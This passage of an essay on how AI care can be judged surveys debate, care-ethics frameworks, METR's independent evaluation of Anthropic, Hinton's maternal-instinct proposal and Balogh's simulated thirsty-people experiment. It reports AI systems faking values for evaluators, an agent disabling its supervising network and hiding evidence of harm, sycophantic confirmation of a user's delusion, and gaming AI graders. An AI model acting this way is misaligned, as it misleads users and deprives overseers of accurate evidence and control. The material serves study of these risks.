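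Most of these experiments test whether a judge can recognise the correct answer, and TASTE measures whether the judge agrees with experts. Neither measures whether a person was well served. Kenton and colleagues list value judgements and trade-offs among the tasks that most need debate, but they had to test it on mathematics because they needed correct answers to measure the result.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

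Suppose two men with equally bad knees each ask an AI whether to have an operation. The operation has a 60% chance of easing the pain, takes three months to recover from, and will make kneeling difficult. A debate might establish these facts even if the judge knows no medicine. One man is a retired driver who can hardly sleep because of the pain. The other sleeps well enough and kneels to pray five times a day. Given the same facts, the first man could choose the operation and the second could refuse it, and no medical expert could mark either decision wrong without asking the man what he cares about.

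Each man could judge the debate himself, since he knows more about his own life than either AI. But the debaters would then compete to persuade him about what matters as well as what is true. If one of them described a life without pain so vividly that he stopped thinking about prayer, its opponent would have no false statement to refute.

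## Judging care without the dependents' verdict

When a dependent can't judge his care even with help, the carer can ask other people how he is doing, examine his condition, or find out what he can do for himself. Care ethicists and AI researchers have proposed all three. Somebody still has to decide what counts as good for him, and if he has no part in that decision, a carer may overrule him without good reason.

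### Outside observers

Tronto (2013) lets others assess care when the receiver can't respond. In the same passage, she says that animals, plants and environments do respond. A plant responds by wilting, and the gardener judges from this whether she has watered it enough. So even when only the cared-for can respond, another person can judge the care. Bennett mostly agrees, but asks who could know better than the receiver whether the care has met his needs.

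If a patient can't judge his own care, someone else might do it, such as a nurse who has looked after many similar patients or a sister who knew him before he fell ill. The two may disagree, as staff and relatives often do about a resident with dementia, so the verdict can depend on who judges. Families seldom have to discuss who that should be, but as Tronto has argued, good institutions have to spell out much that families take for granted.

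Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have tried to spell out what care ethics requires of AI. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out their six principles. Attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness correspond to Tronto's four phases of care. Solidarity is about cooperation between groups, and symbiosis is about keeping each AI system local and limited.

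The project replaces Tronto's care-receiving with responsiveness. As its website, Civic AI, describes it, the people closest to a harm define that harm and help write the tests an AI system has to pass. Anyone can challenge the system's decisions. Urgent challenges get an answer within 48 hours, ordinary ones within a week and complex ones within 30 days. The operator must fix the problem or publish a reason for not doing so.

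The site illustrates this with a city's chatbot that handles claims after a flood. Speakers of one language notice that it has mistranslated the rules about what proof they need. The project pays local groups to submit a test of translation quality, which the chatbot fails, and it pauses. From then on it sends doubtful translations to bilingual staff instead of rejecting the claims. Any later version has to pass the same test before release.

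These observers are better judges than the engineers because they speak the language. By comparing results, they can also discover problems that none of them could discover alone. A woman whose claim fails may think she filled in the form badly, but twenty neighbours with the same result will suspect the chatbot. However, this process starts only when somebody notices a harm. If the chatbot paid everyone a tenth less than the rules allow, the neighbours' payments would be consistent with each other, and probably nobody would complain.

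Civic AI's main proposed measure of responsiveness is "trust-under-loss". After a bad outcome and an attempted repair, the operator asks the people affected whether they now trust the system more. This still measures approval, which a gracious apology might raise even if the repair failed. The project also counts completed repairs and checks whether the same harm recurs within 90 days, neither of which an apology can improve. It recommends setting a good-enough level for each community, because operators who chase ever higher scores may start gaming the measures.

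Civic AI answers the objection that public deliberation is too slow for AI by proposing that communities deliberate about the limits, so that the AI could act quickly within them. It also addresses the objection that a sufficiently capable AI might correct errors better than any democratic process, arguing that people should have a say because the decisions affect their lives, whether or not their input improves the decisions. That is a good reason to let people judge, but it doesn't make their judgements accurate. The site explicitly leaves open who draws the boundaries of a local community, which would partly determine whose judgement counts.

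One commenter on a talk by Tang thought the framework took for granted that AI systems already do roughly what their makers intend. Tang replied that it addresses a different problem, how to stop many loyal systems from coming into conflict. Another commenter imagined an AI so persuasive that its community stays committed to whatever values it promotes. Such a community would presumably write tests that its AI passes. Tang answered a similar worry by saying that a community can rewrite its AI's rules whenever its values change, but this doesn't help if the AI keeps those values from changing. The community would then be like the user who rated Claude highly after it had confirmed his delusion.

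The project has tried a similar process in social care. Civic AI describes how technology providers drafted a pledge, care professionals issued demands for training and investment, and people receiving care wrote a statement of what matters most to them. A joint group then checked that the final document reflected all the contributions. Someone who can't assess the software in his care home can still contribute to such a statement.

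Consultation alone may not be enough. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warn of "care-washing", in which companies talk about users' wellbeing while serving their own interests. They expect broad consultation to favour whoever has the most resources, and call for minimum standards and independent oversight.

### Evaluators inside the company

Flood victims who can test a chatbot's translations still can't see how its developer trains it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators therefore examine the unpublished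 material and report their conclusions to the public.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. It says they should also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

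METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers advance faster. The agreement allowed METR to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and even researchers at both organisations who had seen all of it were unsure how to interpret it.

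METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had reviewed another part of the same risk report in October, on older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing. But they had seen only the internal version of the report. Evaluators with deeper access see more of a company's secrets, so they may have to leave more out of what they publish. The public must then take METR's conclusions largely on trust, as a patient does with a second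 opinion.

SE Gyges (2026) questioned that trust in September, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such connections would probably have to decline the audit. METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence that the two aren't too close, but it doesn't show that METR has any authority Anthropic couldn't take away.

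Anthropic chose METR as a judge, whereas the flood victims in Tang and Green's example qualify as judges because the chatbot harmed them. METR's staff know far more about AI than the flood victims do, but a model that detects it is being tested may mislead them too. METR's reviews assess dangers to society, so they don't show whether an AI gave good advice to someone with a bad knee.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

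An observer can also judge care by what happened to the person, rather than by opinions of it. If an AI put people's welfare first, this standard could give it a reason to look after those who can't judge it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, wants to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it will put people's welfare first. A mother is far more capable than her baby but usually still puts the baby's needs first.

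*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) dates the proposal to a conference speech in August 2025. When asked that November whether work on it had begun, Hinton answered "Not really" and said, "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself." He also believes that a caring AI would not want to switch off its care, even if it could. He returned to the proposal in a lecture in Vienna in 2026.

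A mother can love her baby without knowing why it is crying, so an AI with maternal instincts would still need evidence of whether its care was working. Without that evidence, it could easily fall into the maternalism that Kittay warns against. Tang objects that parents and children live at similar speeds, while AI may come to act thousands of times faster than people. Children also grow up, but adults in the care of a superior AI might depend on it permanently.

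Green and colleagues deny that AI systems care in the human sense. They fear that people who accept that technology can care will expect less of care and come to tolerate technology replacing human company. They were writing about AI companies, but the point also applies to Hinton's proposal.

Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, accepts the comparison but first asks how a machine could learn to care. An AI whose goals and information don't depend on what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harm, so somebody has to make it take those outcomes into account.

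### A small world of thirsty people

Balogh simulated a small world in which a few people sometimes become thirsty and ask for water. An AI has two steps in which to bring it. The AI can instead work on its own task for a reward, or do a faster version that earns slightly more but leaves no time to help. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes one step.

People who receive clean water when they ask for it thank the AI, which is worth 3 points to it. But Balogh doesn't use their thanks to judge the care. The AI starts with a fixed list of things that can happen to a person. Relieving someone's thirst scores 1, as does anything else that does no harm. Failing to meet a request in time scores 0.2, and poisoning scores 0. The grade of an action also depends on what the AI can still do afterwards:

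grade of an action = the lower of its immediate score and the best grade the AI can still guarantee at the next step.

Suppose someone has asked for water, the water is poisoned and two steps are left. If the AI works on its own task first, nothing bad happens to the person during that step, so waiting has an immediate score of 1. But the water will still be poisoned at the last step. Giving it to the person then would score 0, and doing anything else, including replacing it, would miss the deadline and score 0.2. The grade for waiting is the lower of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.2. If the AI replaces the water immediately, it can deliver clean water at the next step, so replacing it gets a grade of 1.

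| Action with poisoned water and two steps left | Immediate score | Grade once the future counts |
|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast version of its own task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do its own task and wait | 1 | 0.2 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

A veto then rules out every action graded below 0.5, which leaves only replacing the water. The AI takes whichever permitted action earns it the most, but must choose the least harmful action if none reaches 0.5.

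Balogh also considered penalizing the AI for causing harm, but a fixed penalty can work only if there is a limit on how many points the AI can earn from its own task. If helping earns the AI 3 points of thanks and causing harm loses it c points, it does better by causing harm once its own task earns more than 3 + c. With a penalty of 1,000 points, that threshold is 1,003. With no penalty, thanks would be the AI's only incentive to help, and it would neglect people once its own task earned more than 3 points.

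During training, a supervising network, which Balogh calls the mother, checks what the AI proposes to do, steps in when it would cause harm, and teaches it the grades. Balogh then removes the mother. In the main test, the AI trained with two people and then moved to a world with four, where its own reward rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the veto never let a wrong action through, and the AI caused no avoidable harm. In a comparison version, the AI learned only the immediate scores. From the first step without the mother, the veto allowed it to wait when there was poisoned water, and four of the five runs had led to harm by the end.

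Balogh also tested whether the judgements would survive further learning designed to make harmful and harmless actions look alike to the networks. In some networks, Balogh blocked or shrank changes that would have spoiled the required judgements, and these protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Of the three unprotected networks, two forbade every action in some situations, and the third allowed the AI to say something harmful.

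The results give only limited support to Hinton's belief that a caring AI would keep its care. The veto held no matter how much reward the AI could get by neglecting people, but it did not protect the mother. When Balogh let the AI switch the mother off during training, doing so gave it more reward whenever people's thanks were worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. Balogh has no general result on whether an AI would choose to keep the veto.

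Balogh also worked out what happens if the AI learns its grades partly from a source that always reports that everything is fine. If this source has a weight of f, the grade for an unmet request rises from 0.2 to

0.2(1 − f) + f = 0.2 + 0.8f.

It reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when f is 0.375, and the grade for poisoning reaches it when f is 0.5. In runs with weights from 0.40 to 0.55, the veto began allowing wrong actions after 11 to 27 updates. The AI took another 129 to 535 updates to start choosing a wrong action more than once in a thousand times, because it first had to discover that such actions were rewarded. A developer who watched only for actual harm would have noticed the problem late. Users who praise an AI whether or not it served them would have much the same effect as this source.

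### When the AI controls the evidence

Judging the AI by people's condition works only if somebody can observe that condition. Balogh therefore added an action called "hide", which earns as much reward as the fast task, leaves the thirsty person waiting and falsifies the evidence. In one version, the AI's observer reports that all is well. In another, the person disappears from view just before the deadline. Balogh tested one AI that had learned from reports and another graded on people's condition.

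When the reports were false, the AI that had learned from them hid at nearly every step, and somebody was waiting about half the time. It caused 22 times as much harm as was unavoidable, while the reports showed none. The other AI caused only unavoidable harm, although nobody had told it not to hide. It did equally well when the person disappeared from view, because its list of harms counted a request that vanished without relief as unmet.

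An AI might also fake the relief itself. Balogh concedes that no outside observer could then detect the harm, and that the person's thanks would have to be the evidence. So in the hardest case, a method designed to avoid relying on people's responses has to rely on them. Relying on them works for thirst, because a thirsty person knows that he is still thirsty. It may not work for a hungry baby with a dummy, who would seem content and give no sign of hunger.

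Balogh's guarantees also require a correct list of harms, a complete description of the possible situations and correct predictions of what each action will lead to. Small changes to the world can break these guarantees. For example, the old grades were meant for one request at a time. If two people ask for water at once and two steps remain, those grades let the AI spend one step on its own task, which leaves only enough time to serve one of them. The old grades also fail when the water can run out.

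Thirst is a fairly easy harm to list because nearly everyone wants it relieved. The people in Balogh's world also ask for water when they need it and never refuse it. But a man who doesn't know his software is unsafe won't ask anyone to fix it. Someone fasting for religious reasons is thirsty but doesn't want water, and an AI that treated all thirst as harm would push him to drink. A single list also couldn't rank knee pain against the ability to kneel in a way that suited both the praying man and the retired driver.

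Outside a simulation, carers can measure parts of a person's condition with growth charts, pain scales and blood tests. A developer could check whether the programs an AI wrote withstood attacks, or whether people who took its financial advice got out of debt. These measurements don't depend on the verdict of the people being helped, but those people still need a say in choosing them. Otherwise, a doctor could measure only pain and count the operation on the praying man's knee as a success.

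### What the person can do afterwards

A carer can also judge her care by what the person she cares for becomes able to do. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, holds that true care helps people to look after each other and, where possible, to stop needing care. He discusses E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds, houses and doctors everyone. People revere the machine, and most of them would probably have rated its care highly, but they have lost the ability to support one another.

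A carer who wants more for someone than his satisfaction will sometimes refuse what he asks. Christian suggests four grounds for refusing, without choosing between them. One of his examples is a compulsive gambler. An AI that infers people's goals from their behaviour would help him gamble. Suppose the gambler asks an AI to place another bet.

The AI could refuse the gambler because somebody else objects, such as his wife or the company that built the AI. Christian compares this to a parent who stops her child from pushing metal into a socket because she doesn't want him electrocuted. Developers can easily find out what other people want, and they already train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help building a bomb. But this reason for refusing is the most open to abuse, because it can justify a refusal that does the gambler no good.

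An AI could refuse a gambler's request because his future self would be grateful. A developer could test this with hindsight feedback, for example by asking gamblers a year later whether they were glad of the refusal. But a carer can justify almost any refusal by predicting gratitude that may never come.

The AI could instead serve what Christian calls a "higher" purpose. If the gambler is also saving for a house, the AI could ask him when he is calm which goal should take priority when they conflict. It would then rely on his judgement about something he knows better than anyone. But if nobody asks him, the carer may treat whichever goal she prefers as the higher one.

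Finally, the AI could appeal to the gambler's objective well-being. Christian cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge showing that wanting and liking involve distinct brain systems, so the gambler may crave a bet he won't enjoy. A carer could track his debts and his sleep. But a man who bets small sums may think an exciting evening is worth a bad night, and measuring his sleep can't show that he is wrong.

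Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) focuses more on how to help than on when to refuse. It starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that people who leave everything to AI will become like passengers on a cruise ship and forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could lose something more basic, the capacity to care about anything. Current AI systems mostly give people what they ask for, but Rousse wants systems that help people practise caring.

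Rousse divides this capacity into four skills and asks whether an AI system strengthens or replaces each one. A man who has quarrelled with his brother, for example, has to let the quarrel trouble him, put the trouble into words, commit himself to a reconciliation that may fail, and, if he promises to visit, keep the promise or make up for breaking it. If an AI writes his letter and arranges the visit, the letter may be better than one he could write, but he loses practice in most of these skills. An AI that asks what he wants his brother to know leaves the work to him and may make it easier.

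Researchers could measure this by taking the AI away and seeing how people manage, though Rousse doesn't propose a measure. They could randomly assign people either an AI that drafts difficult letters or one that only asks questions. After three months, everyone would write a letter alone, and readers who didn't know which AI each writer had used would judge the letters. The writers' own opinions would be a poor guide, since students in active classes felt they had learned less when they had learned more. Tang and Green have a similar measure for communities, called exit readiness. Civic AI defines it as whether a system could shut down or hand over its work without anyone losing rights or services. Operators would rehearse the shutdown or handover.

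Being troubled by a quarrel is much harder to measure than writing a letter, so a developer who relied on such tests might protect only the skills that are easy to test. A stronger capacity to care also may not benefit anyone. Rousse regards this kind of caring as morally neutral and points out that drug cartels care about their operations too.

Not every dependent can become more capable. Christian accepts that care at the end of life can't aim at independence, though the carer can still prepare the person for what is coming. A resident with advanced dementia will lose abilities however well his carers treat him. To judge their care fairly, they would have to compare his condition with what it would have been without that care, which nobody can observe.

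A carer who values abilities too highly can also be paternalistic. A man with two jobs who asks an AI to fill in his tax form may not want to learn about tax. If the AI makes him fill it in himself to build his skills, it imposes a lesson he didn't ask for. In Sharma and colleagues' test conversation, the tired user asked not to have to make a decision, yet Rousse's test also seems to favour the reply that handed it back to him. An AI could ask people which skills they want to keep and do the rest for them, but after years of help they may not know which skills they have lost.
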